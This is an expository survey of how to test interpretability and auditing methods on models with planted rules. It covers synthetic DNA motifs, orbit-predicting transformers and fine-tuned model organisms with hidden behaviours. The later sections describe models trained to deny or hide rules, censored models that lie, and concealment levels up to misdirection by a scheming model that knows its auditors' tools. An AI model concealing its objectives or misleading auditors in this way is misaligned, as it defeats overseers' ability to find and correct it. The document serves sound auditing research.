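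In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) generated random 500-letter DNA sequences, with A, C, G and T equally likely. They took real motifs from JASPAR, a public database. A motif is usually a table of how often each letter occurs at each position, so they drew a new copy from the table each time and inserted it somewhere in the central 100 letters. The network was trained only on the sequences and their labels, "binds" or "does not bind".

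The rules can be more complicated than whether one motif is present. In a dataset modelled on the protein REST, the positive sequences contained the left and right halves of a motif at one of several permitted distances. A quarter of the negative sequences contained only the left half, a quarter only the right half, and the rest neither, so a network could not do well by looking for only one half. In another dataset, half of the negatives contained the same motif as the positives, followed by a second motif that cancelled its effect. Software such as *inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2025) lets a designer set the positions, orientations and combinations of motifs, and records every insertion in a file that can serve as the answer key.

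The answer key is wrong if the background happens to contain a motif. A six-letter string can start at 495 places in a 500-letter background and has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching at each, so a background contains 0.12 accidental copies on average. Tseng and colleagues therefore expected over 12% of backgrounds to contain a perfect match to a motif of that length. Counting the opposite strand, which proteins can also read, roughly doubles this average. A ten-letter string turns up in only about one background in 2,000, while a four-letter string occurs about twice in an average background.

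An accidental copy of a motif in a sequence labelled "does not bind" gives the network false evidence about the rule. It also distorts the scoring, because a method that correctly identifies the copy is penalised for a false positive. Tseng and colleagues therefore scanned the backgrounds in both directions and filtered out close matches to any motif used in the simulation. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, instead scanned the finished sequences to identify both accidental and planted copies.

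*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) describes a team that discovered the problem only after training. They had planted motifs for RNA-binding proteins, typically four to eight letters long, using a tool designed for DNA motifs of ten to fifteen letters. In the sequences where their network was least certain, an attribution method highlighted another protein's motif that had arisen by chance in the background. This revealed a mistake in the answer key, and the team switched to the longer DNA motifs.

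Scoring should also record more than whether the method found the motif. For each planted motif, Tseng and colleagues measured how closely the best answer matched it and how many times the method reported it. They also counted extraneous motifs, which matched nothing they had planted. On a dataset with one planted motif, a common pipeline that scores the importance of each letter and clusters the high-scoring stretches reported the motif 17 times, along with ten extraneous ones. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it found the motif. Reading the filters in the network's first layer produced only four versions of the motif and one extraneous pattern, but the best match was much worse. Ordinary training tends to spread a motif across several filters and layers, so an investigator who reads one filter may see only part of it.

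Tseng and colleagues avoided this problem with a new kind of network, whose training penalises filters that respond to overlapping stretches of DNA. The network yielded the motif once and nothing extraneous. This may be a good way to do biology, but it is unsuitable for testing extraction from ordinary networks, because it removes the realistic concealment.

A second kind of score measures how well a method locates motifs. Tseng and colleagues calculated precision, the share of reported motif copies that were real, and recall, the share of real copies that the method reported. Prakash and colleagues ranked every letter in a sequence by its importance score and measured how well the ranking separated letters inside motifs from those outside. A method can locate a motif well without describing it, so a designer should decide whether a biologist would need the location or the description.

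### Accurate predictions without the planted law

Physics has rules that are shorter than most biological ones and known exactly. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this law to simulate ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

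If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have been able to learn related quantities from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the network on many small datasets whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, then looked at how it extended each pattern to new cases. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

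They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces directly. For our solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it further on 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples. The search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

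An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how this can happen. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of moves, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The network had originally been trained to predict moves, and different boards can allow the same ones. It is safest to assume that a network has learned a planted rule when it can't do its task without that rule.

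Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to more specific causes. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialised vector, so at the start of training, the vectors of neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its vector had an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, a network can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on their square.

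They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. Its predictions improved, but Newton's law still didn't appear. What finally produced it was limiting the network to the last two positions. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³,

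where r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. To predict well from two positions, a network has to work out something equivalent to the last term. If it can see a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why the orbits are ellipses.

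Linear readouts from the two networks matched this account. From the network given two positions, they recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's parameters with about 0.9. From the network given a hundred positions, they recovered the force with about 0.9 and the ellipse's parameters with 0.998. The difference is one of degree, and a readout can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem to one planet and one time interval. Still, the experiment suggests that the data did not cause the earlier failure, since the same orbits led to different internal descriptions depending on how much of the past the network could see.

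The network with the longer context predicted better over long stretches, so a red team that kept the best predictor would discard the network that represented Newton's law most clearly. Ellipses and the inverse-square law are also both correct descriptions of the orbits, so an investigator who correctly reported ellipses from the longer-context network would score zero if the answer key contained only the inverse-square law.

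Networks trained on real biological data show the same gap between prediction and explanation. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders applied to protein language models have recovered features that match established concepts such as binding sites. It describes weaker results for Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from measurements of gene activity in single cells. One study of their attention patterns found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes control which. Another found that single-cell models did not yet outperform simpler baselines at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

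Two genes may be active together because one switches on the other or because a third gene controls both. If the training data contain only undisturbed cells, both explanations may fit the data equally well, and training then does not favour the true one. A designer who plants a causal rule should therefore include simulated experiments in the training data, or at least check that the rule predicts something that correlation alone would not.

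Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world, and that training must encourage models to organise knowledge into reusable mechanisms. The first point is right and easy to forget. The second may be the better route to new science, but it doesn't make extraction methods pointless, since the protein models had learned real biology without such encouragement. A failed extraction could mean either that the model never formed a reusable mechanism or that the method missed it.

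### Checking that the network stores the rule

Suppose a method recovers the planted rule from 30 of 100 networks. If all 100 stored the rule, the method has a success rate of 30%. If only 40 did, its success rate on those is 75%, and the main problem lies in the training. Ignoring lucky guesses,

recovery rate = (share of networks that store the rule) × (share of those from which the method recovers it).

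The red team has to estimate the first share before anyone uses the recovery rate to judge the method. It should look for cases where the rule and the likely shortcuts lead to different predictions, because the orbit experiments show that accuracy on new data of the same kind isn't enough. The red team controls the simulator, so it can double the sun's mass, start a planet at an unfamiliar distance, or delete half of a motif, and then check whether the network's prediction changes as the rule requires.

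Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, turned this kind of check into a score. Their network converts recordings of a person's movements into the signal that a radar would receive. The relevant law is the Doppler formula f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the radar, λ is the radar's wavelength and f is the resulting frequency shift. Neither v nor f appeared in the training data. Chen and colleagues multiplied the speed by various factors α, left the sideways motion alone, and measured how strongly the network's predicted frequency responded. If n(α) is the network's response, g(α) is the response that the law requires and ḡ is the average of g(α), the score is

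1 − Σ(n(α) − g(α))² / Σ(g(α) − ḡ)², summed over the values of α.

A network that follows the law exactly scores 1. They limited α to about 1.16 in either direction because the radar can't resolve faster movements, so it would make no sense to require the law to hold there. They then transplanted activations from the altered recordings into the network's run on the original ones, and found that half of its components were enough to recover 91% of its agreement with the law. This is better evidence than a readout because it shows that those components affect the network's behaviour.

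The red team could also search the activations for the rule, which is much easier because it already knows the rule. But it shouldn't discard a network just because the search fails. The network may store the rule in a form the search can't detect, and discarding such networks would leave only the ones that are easy to interpret. The red team should use the behavioural check to decide whether a network counts as having learned the rule, and it can use the internal search to help explain the results.

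Two further controls test whether the extraction method works at all. One is a case in which the rule is certainly available. Vafa and colleagues partly had this control in their model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It showed that symbolic regression could find Newton's law in good predictions, but not that anyone could have extracted the law from a transformer that contained it. A transformer trained directly to output forces would be a closer comparison. The other is a clean decoy. Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019), in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, suggest shuffling a dataset's labels to remove any true signal. A network trained on DNA with shuffled labels has no binding rule, so any rule a method extracts from it is a false alarm.

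Newton's law is a poor choice for a blind test because every investigator already knows it. Someone who reports an inverse-square law after studying a network trained on planets may have learned nothing from the network. The red team could instead make the force inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.3. Orbits under that law generally don't close into ellipses, so fitting an ellipse would no longer work as a shortcut.

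Networks that fail the behavioural check still belong in the results. A scientist who trains a network on real data can't be sure it has found the underlying law, and an average-case standard should include that risk. The fairest approach is to count these networks separately and give credit for a correct description of what they do instead. The correct description of Vafa and colleagues' orbit network would have been that it applies no single law of gravity. That description would have kept an astronomer from publishing one of the five formulas.

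### How close simulated data come to nature

Even if a network stores a rule naturally, the rule can be unrealistically easy to find because the data were too simple. Weber and colleagues advise designers to compare summaries of simulated and real data, choosing properties that matter in the field. They also cite FlowCAP-II, a contest for software that analyses measurements of individual cells, where some datasets were too easy or too hard to distinguish between methods. Several programs achieved perfect scores on two of the datasets, and no program did well on a third.

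Tseng and colleagues tested their methods on both simulated and experimental data. A standard pipeline located between 53% and 86% of the planted motif copies in the simulated datasets, but under 3% of the binding sites in the experimental ones. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since the experimental answer key came from separate measurements of where proteins had bound, and nobody knows which of those sites the network had learned to use. The new network predicted binding more accurately than both of its competitors on all six simulated datasets, but on none of the five experimental ones. Motifs were the only informative signal in the simulations, whereas real DNA contains other clues that an ordinary network can use, such as the overall proportion of G and C.

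Prakash and colleagues tried to close part of this gap by starting from real DNA. They located the motifs, scrambled the rest of each sequence while preserving the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of letters, and put the motifs back in their original places. Negative sequences also kept their motifs, so the network had to learn from how motifs were arranged and combined. A method based on GradCAM, a technique from image recognition, had done well on a simpler simulation but did poorly on this one. Given one positive and one negative sequence, the networks ranked the positive one higher only 77% to 85% of the time. They may therefore never have learned some of the motifs that the methods missed, which is another reason to check first what a network has stored.

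A designer can adjust the difficulty by changing the motifs. Ferenc and colleagues varied their length and their information content, which is 2 bits at a position where only one letter is allowed and 0 where all four are equally likely. The motif-finding program they tested began to succeed at about six letters and an average of 1.4 bits per position, although it could also find shorter motifs with more information per position and longer ones with less. The program takes only the sequences as input, not a network. If it finds the planted motif in the training data, recovering the same motif from a network doesn't show that interpreting the network added anything. Scientists usually have the data, so the blue team should have them too, and the test should measure how much the network adds.

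Even a well-chosen rule may be easier to read from a network that has learned no other rules. A network trained on one motif has little need for superposition, whereas one trained on the human genome has to fit thousands of patterns into the same layers. Planting several rules at once, or mixing a planted rule into real data as Weber and colleagues suggest, should make the network store rules more like the networks scientists study in practice.

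Training from scratch is practical for networks of this size. Tseng and colleagues used a single graphics processor for all their models. Training a large language model from scratch for every planted rule would cost far too much, so testers usually fine-tune an existing one. They then have to check whether the added rule is as hard to find as one the model learned through ordinary training.

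## Checking that a fine-tuned rule is neither too easy nor too hard to find

Fine-tuning plants a rule by training the model on thousands of examples about one thing. This can make the rule stand out from everything else in the model, so methods find it too easily. It can also damage the model, so methods fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. Test designers who don't check for both problems may measure how well methods cope with fine-tuning instead of how well they find rules.

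### The trace that narrow training leaves

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues measured the first problem in 33 model organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Another six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and one had come to favour cats after training on lists of numbers.

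To compute the trace, the researchers ran each model and its original version on the same text and recorded the activations in the middle layer. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, repeated this for 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). For token j, the trace is

d(j) = average over texts of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)],

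where h(j) is the list of activations at that token. If fine-tuning on false baking advice changed only how a model handles baking, d(j) should contain nothing about cakes when the texts are about other things.

d(j) contained a great deal of information. The researchers translated it into words using the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope inserts activations into a prompt where each word appears twice, so the model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the activations represent. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, one of the top words was "culinary". The researchers also used d(j) for activation steering. When they asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began explaining how to bake a cake instead.

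They then gave these readings to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. GPT-5 identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms when it had the readings and could ask the model five questions, compared with 39% when it had fifty questions and no readings. It got many of the details right for 30% of the organisms with the readings and 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training leaves little or no such trace. A tool that relies on the trace could therefore do very well on a testbed but find nothing in a model that learned an unwanted behavior during broad training.

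The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lay along d with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = h_tuned − P(h_tuned − h_original), where P = ddᵀ/|d|² keeps only the part of a vector that lies along d.

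All three models the researchers tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The third became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but the same happened when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents greatly weakened the trace, and with 40,000 web texts the investigator could no longer reliably name even the broad subject. But the models, especially a small Llama model, also tended to learn the false facts less strongly, so mixing may have made some rules harder to find simply by making them weaker.

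### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

Researchers can separate these explanations only by comparing models that show a behaviour equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues did this for three behaviours in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). The behaviours were giving eight pieces of false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and bringing submarines into conversations about the military.

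They planted each behaviour with seven training recipes. Two used example conversations and two used synthetic documents, and one recipe in each pair added an equal amount of unrelated data. Two more used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred of two answers to the same prompt relative to the other. One of these also added unrelated data.

The seventh recipe was meant to be more realistic. OLMo 2 is a small language model whose training data are public, including the data for a DPO stage near the end of training. Szablewski and colleagues altered some of those data to fit the behaviour and reran the whole stage. For the Italian food preference, they rewrote existing answers to mention Italian dishes. The model then learned the preference along with everything else it learned in that stage, rather than afterwards. The researchers also applied the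 recipes to a small Gemma model, and repeat runs and alternative training data brought the total to 61 models.

The expression rate is how often a model shows its planted behaviour in the situations meant to trigger it. The researchers measured it on 435 prompts per model and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the recipes roughly matched. These are the rates for the OLMo models, leaving out two submarine models that failed a later check:

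| Behaviour | Before planting | Altered original data | Other recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake advice | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

The researchers aimed to keep how often each model showed its behaviour within six percentage points of the rate for the model trained on altered original data. Only the cake models trained on documents missed this target, and only slightly. But when a behaviour is rare, a gap of six points can be a large relative difference. One of the Italian food models showed its preference more than 1.5 times as often as another, which could explain some of the difference in how easily investigators found it.

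Even so, the training recipe made a large difference. Using activation oracles, an investigator who didn't know the behaviour identified it 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% in models trained on altered original data. Those models were also among the hardest to read by steering. No other ranking of recipes held across behaviours and tools, so a designer can't pick one recipe and correct for its known difficulty.

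Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students. A student starts as a clean model and learns from conversations written by a teacher, which is a model that already shows the behaviour. Most of the teachers were the models described above, and the rest had only a prompt telling them how to behave. The researchers paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and the reverse, because a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits even from unrelated data. At matched expression rates, activation oracles did much worse on students of trained teachers than on models trained directly:

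| Models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that the data for direct fine-tuning have an unnatural style, which leaves its own traces in the model. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, where the behaviour appears in the teacher's usual style. This makes students difficult test cases that take little work to produce, but it doesn't make them realistic. The models trained on altered original data are arguably more realistic, because their training imitates how a real model could pick up a habit. Students of DPO teachers are about as hard to interpret, but perhaps for different reasons.

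Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect once expression rates matched. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour substantially harder to find twice, substantially easier twice, and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing reliably made training harder to detect, but they used different tools, and they kept the number of documents fixed and let the strength of the planted facts fall. Wang and colleagues later examined the OLMo cake models trained on documents and found that about a quarter of the words they read from the activation differences concerned the training subject, with or without mixing.

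Submarine models trained on synthetic data were generally harder to read than those trained on data adapted from existing sources, even when the behaviour and training objective were the same. Changing the order of the data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which were already hard to read, so there was little room for the scores to vary.

Some of these differences depend on whether investigators receive the original model as well as the altered one. In the main results, the tools had both. Without the original, activation oracles did about equally well on all the OLMo models that favoured Italian food. An auditor of a real model often has no clean version to compare it with, so a test designer should withhold the original unless the method's users will have one.

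Szablewski and colleagues tested harmless behaviours in models with only about a billion weights, and the pattern may differ in larger models. But their results show that a method's score on one recipe is a poor guide to how it would do on another.

### When damage hides the rule

Fine-tuning can also make a rule too hard to find. Suppose a car-buying model has learned to answer every question with a single "yes" or "no". If an investigator prefills its reply with "yes, because", the model may stop there. Prefilling has then failed because the model has lost the ability to explain itself, which a real model would probably still have.

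In *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), Daniel Tan and colleagues report damage across many published model organisms. Most had become less consistent when choosing between two options. Many still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but followed instructions worse and predicted ordinary web text less accurately. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. A maker of AuditBench replied that the AuditBench team had trained those models without reasoning and had based its core results on other models. Another commenter thought most of the models were still about as good as assistants as they had been before, and that the real problem was that their planted behaviours were too conspicuous.

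Wang and colleagues propose checking for damage with four measures. The first two are accuracy on MMLU and the quality of chat answers on MT-Bench, as graded by a language model. For the third, a language model tries to tell the altered model's written reasoning on school mathematics problems from the original's. The fourth is the share of words read from the activation difference that relate to the planted behaviour. They convert each result to a score that is 1 when the model is indistinguishable from the original:

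- Knowledge = min(accuracy / original accuracy, 1)
- Chat = min(quality / original quality, 1)
- Reasoning = min(2 × (1 − judge's accuracy), 1)
- Activations = 1 − share of related words

The reasoning score is 1 when the judge can't tell the models apart, and so is right half the time, and 0 when the judge is always right.

Wang and colleagues applied the measures to Zhong and colleagues' car-buying models, then planted the same rules again, using DPO instead of training the model to reproduce the right answers. For the twenty models with the most complicated rules, the averages were as follows, with scores in brackets:

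| Measure | Original model | Published models | Retrained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 57.6% | 54.6% (0.95) | 55.2% (0.96) |
| Chat quality, out of 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 (0.80) | 6.9 (0.92) |
| Judge's accuracy | 50% | 76.0% (0.48) | 57.6% (0.84) |
| Related words in activations | 0% | 0.7% (0.99) | 0.9% (0.99) |

A designer who checked only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

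Wang and colleagues then tested whether damage affects the search for a rule, using 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Among models with the same planted behaviour, the logit lens revealed more about that behaviour in those that kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). For example, the lens showed a range of naval words in the submarine models trained with DPO, but only a few in the more damaged models trained on conversations.

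The correlation doesn't show that damage hid the rules. Nearly all the DPO models scored higher than their counterparts on general knowledge and the logit lens, so DPO may preserve knowledge and also happen to store rules in a form the lens can read. The correlation also disappeared for activation oracles, and for the logit lens when it was applied to the difference between the altered and original models.

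The car-buying models provide a better comparison, because each rule exists in two versions. Across 80 rules, changes in the four scores explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved after retraining, beyond what the rules' complexity explained. In one model that decided mainly by brand, "BMW" moved close to the top of the lens's readings when the brand led to a "no". Investigators had usually reported a rule about price alone when using the published version, but they usually included the brand when using the retrained one. Only one of the other eight tools showed a significant relationship, and that result was less robust.

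Comparisons between different rules are much less reliable. The published car-buying models with more general knowledge had rules that were easier to recover, even for an investigator who saw only ten of the model's answers. The model's knowledge can't have helped that investigator, because the answers followed the rule however much the model knew. This is because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to a model's general knowledge when researchers plant them. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for this, the relationship disappeared.

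Damage to a model's general abilities can make a planted rule harder or easier to find. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to favour a particular answer for patients of a certain sex, age or race. Among the models biased by race, the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge. It revealed less in the sex-biased models that had better chat quality. A designer therefore can't measure the damage and adjust the method's score to compensate.

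How hard a model is to read also depends on the method. The OLMo submarine model trained on altered original data was among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, but it was the easiest of the five that Wang and colleagues read with the logit lens alone.

### Planting the rule with less damage

Results from the medical models suggest that the training objective matters. DPO preserved medical knowledge better than training on the desired answers for all three biases, by 0.10 to 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, and the models copied the style of the added data, such as its bullet points. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, although Minder and colleagues' results might seem to support adding it.

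They also recommend merging, which moves the model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

W_merged = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_tuned, with q between 0 and 1.

If a weight was 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.60 afterwards, q = 0.8 gives 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58. Every other weight also keeps 80% of its change. With a LoRA adapter, the designer can do this without retraining by multiplying the adapter's strength by q.

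Merging helps if lowering q reduces the damage faster than it weakens the behaviour. In one model with an age bias, the fine-tuned version gave the biased answer in 72% of relevant cases, and slightly more often at q = 0.8. The rate fell below the required 60% only when q was 0.6 or less. As q fell, the medical knowledge score rose from 0.82 towards 0.97.

This was a favourable example. Of the 315 merged models that Wang and colleagues tried, only 58 still showed the bias often enough in the right cases and rarely enough in the others, compared with 34 of 72 DPO models without merging. Among the models that passed, merging raised the average of all the scores by about 0.01 or less. Merging takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but a designer has to measure the expression rate again afterwards.

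Synthetic documents can also give a model false beliefs that the red team didn't intend. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that models trained on documents about an invented company became more likely to treat other invented things as real. The original Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, and the trained one gave him 55%. An investigator who noticed this confusion might find it hard to tell which false belief the red team had planted.

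Their solution, grafting, needs an early copy of the model from before developers trained it to be an assistant. The designer trains this copy on the documents and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model:

W_grafted = W_finished + (W_early, with documents − W_early).

This avoids both training the finished model directly on the documents and repeating the expensive assistant training. For Harry Potter, grafting reduced the figure from 55% to 25%. Grafted models also stayed closer to a model that had learned from the documents before its assistant training, the more realistic order, than directly trained models did.

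Grafting sometimes weakens the planted behaviour. On a 100-point scale of how strongly Llama models showed four behaviours, the originals averaged 27, directly trained models 75 and grafted models 43. Grafting may therefore do less damage partly because the behaviour it plants is weaker. On Qwen, the gap was much smaller (54 against 61), and grafting still prevented most of the confusion about invented things. Nutter and colleagues measured behaviour, ability and coherence, but not how easily investigators could find the rule, so a designer who uses grafting still has to test that.

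### Four checks, in order

The expression rate comes first, because a weak behaviour can look like a well-hidden one. The designer should measure it on prompts that weren't in the training data and tune each recipe until the rates match. For a gap g between two models to stand out from chance, when both rates are near r, each model needs roughly

2r(1 − r) × (1.96/g)² prompts.

With r = 0.3, a six-point gap needs about 450 prompts and a three-point gap about 1,800. The 435 prompts in *The Model Organism Lottery* could therefore just about support its six-point limit for the cake models, but not a tighter one.

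The next check is whether ordinary questions reveal the rule. Szablewski and colleagues asked each model 1,000 unrelated questions, and the planted behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average and 1% at most in the models they kept. These rates add up over a conversation, so an investigator who asks fifty unrelated questions has a 7% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once at the average rate, and a 39% chance at the highest.

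The researchers also gave samples of the models' answers to a language model that didn't know the planted behaviours. It was too good at identifying the behaviour of the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left submarine models of that type out of their main results.

Some leaks are much larger. Tan and colleagues collected 18,584 answers from AuditBench models trained on documents, without the usual prompt telling the models that they were PRISM-4. About 15% mentioned the fictional assistant or its developer. In a sample of the answers that did, 41% had nothing to do with the question, and about half of these stated the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. By that estimate, roughly 3 in every 100 answers stated the rule outright.

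A commenter on the post described a systematic way to search for leaks. The designer has the model continue many short openings, then compares each continuation's probability under the altered model and a trusted one. The planted behaviour often appears among the 10 or 100 continuations with the largest gaps, which sometimes repeat training examples word for word. The commenter's team reported that auditors with this tool detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average. Designers can run the same search before releasing their models.

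If a model reasons in writing, the designer should also check whether that reasoning reveals the rule. When Wang and colleagues' medical models gave a biased answer, those biased by race openly used the patient's race in their reasoning 79% of the time, but those biased by age used the patient's age only 9% of the time. A designer who wants to know what white-box methods add should use models whose reasoning rarely reveals the rule, or at least report separately how well investigators do by reading the reasoning.

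Once the rule has the right strength and doesn't leak, the designer should measure how much the fine-tuning damaged the model. Wang and colleagues' four measures are a reasonable start, and Tan and colleagues' results are a good reason to add instruction-following and consistency of preferences. The designer should set the acceptable limits before seeing how well any method finds the rule. Otherwise the designer would be tempted to call a model damaged because a favoured method failed on it. Both groups also warn that a designer could optimise a model for these measures without making it more realistic.

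Finally, the designer should plant the same rule with several recipes. These should include more than one training objective and base model, and at least one model trained on altered original data or taught by another model. This check comes last because differences between recipes are hard to interpret until the designer has dealt with unequal expression rates, leaks and damage. If the results still differ, the designer has to decide which recipe is closest to how a real model would learn the rule.

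### What "natural" can mean

Tan and colleagues distinguish realistic training from realistic behaviour. Altering the original training data makes the training more realistic, while merging can make a model behave more like the original model but doesn't change how it learned the rule. Neither method shows that the rule is as hard to find as one that nobody planted. To show that, researchers would need rules that arose on their own and whose correct description they already know.

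Such cases exist, but they are unusual. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were almost 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The other third of the mentions came from responses without that personality, because later training had spread the habit.

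A testbed that allowed almost no leaks would have excluded a model like this. That may be right for a test of white-box methods, but it means the planted rules leak less than some natural ones. A benchmark of natural cases like the goblins would have a different problem. Researchers know about the goblin habit because people noticed it in the models' answers, so a collection of such cases would leave out the habits that nobody noticed and make methods look better than they are.

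Censored models are closer to a natural testbed. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that often refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects or make false statements about them. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows they have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and compiled more than 1,500 true facts to check the answers against. Removing the usual chat format and showing the model examples of truthful answers were among the most effective ways to get the truth, but no technique eliminated false answers.

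The developers of these models trained them to suppress information, not to test interpretability, so the models are a better comparison for adversarial than for realistic concealment. The difficulty also depends on how researchers choose the questions. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes lied about. They expected that on questions the models always refuse, removing the tendency to refuse would have easily beaten the other techniques.

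Researchers who extract knowledge from language models have a much larger supply of natural cases, because every model has learned very many facts that they can check. A designer could plant an obscure false fact about baking and test whether a method recovers it more easily than equally obscure true facts from the original model. If the method did much better on the planted fact, that fact would be too easy to find. The facts would have to be too obscure for investigators to guess, and equally familiar to the two models.

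Auditors have no such supply of hidden objectives, so they don't know how often a real one would resemble one planted through conversations, documents or altered original data. Without those frequencies, they can't calculate a meaningful average across recipes. The average would depend heavily on them, because activation oracles' scores ranged from 41.1% for directly trained models to 5.6% for students of DPO teachers. Real objectives could be even harder to detect, since Szablewski and colleagues expect detection to be more difficult for behaviours that enter a model earlier in training.

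## Training a model to conceal its rule

Auditors have no supply of real hidden objectives, so people who test auditing methods have to train models to hide a rule. A method's score then depends on how hard the red team tried to hide the rule and how much it knew about the auditors' search.

### Five levels of concealment

A designer can choose among five concealment levels, each of which stands for a different real situation:

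| Level | What the red team does | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| No hiding | Plants the rule and stops there | A model that flatters users because flattery earned high ratings |
| Refusal to confess | Trains the model to deny the rule when someone asks | A model that learned to deny a habit because admitting it earned low ratings |
| Resistance to extraction | Finds attacks that draw out a confession, then trains the model to withstand them | A model whose developer trained away the admissions without removing their cause |
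| Active misdirection | Adds features that point investigators towards a wrong answer | A malicious developer fooling an outside evaluator, or a scheming model with a harmless cover story |
| Method-aware concealment | Chooses how to hide the rule knowing how investigators will search | A scheming model that knows its auditors' tools, or a developer who can rehearse the audit in private |

The levels describe what the red team did, and a higher level isn't necessarily harder for every method. To measure how concealment affects a method's performance, a designer should plant the same rule with the same training recipe at several levels, starting with no hiding. The tests described below used different rules and models, so comparing their scores doesn't show the effect of moving up a level.

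### Models that refuse to tell a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use knowledge while denying that they had it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard text encoding, without revealing the instruction. The third answers questions as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

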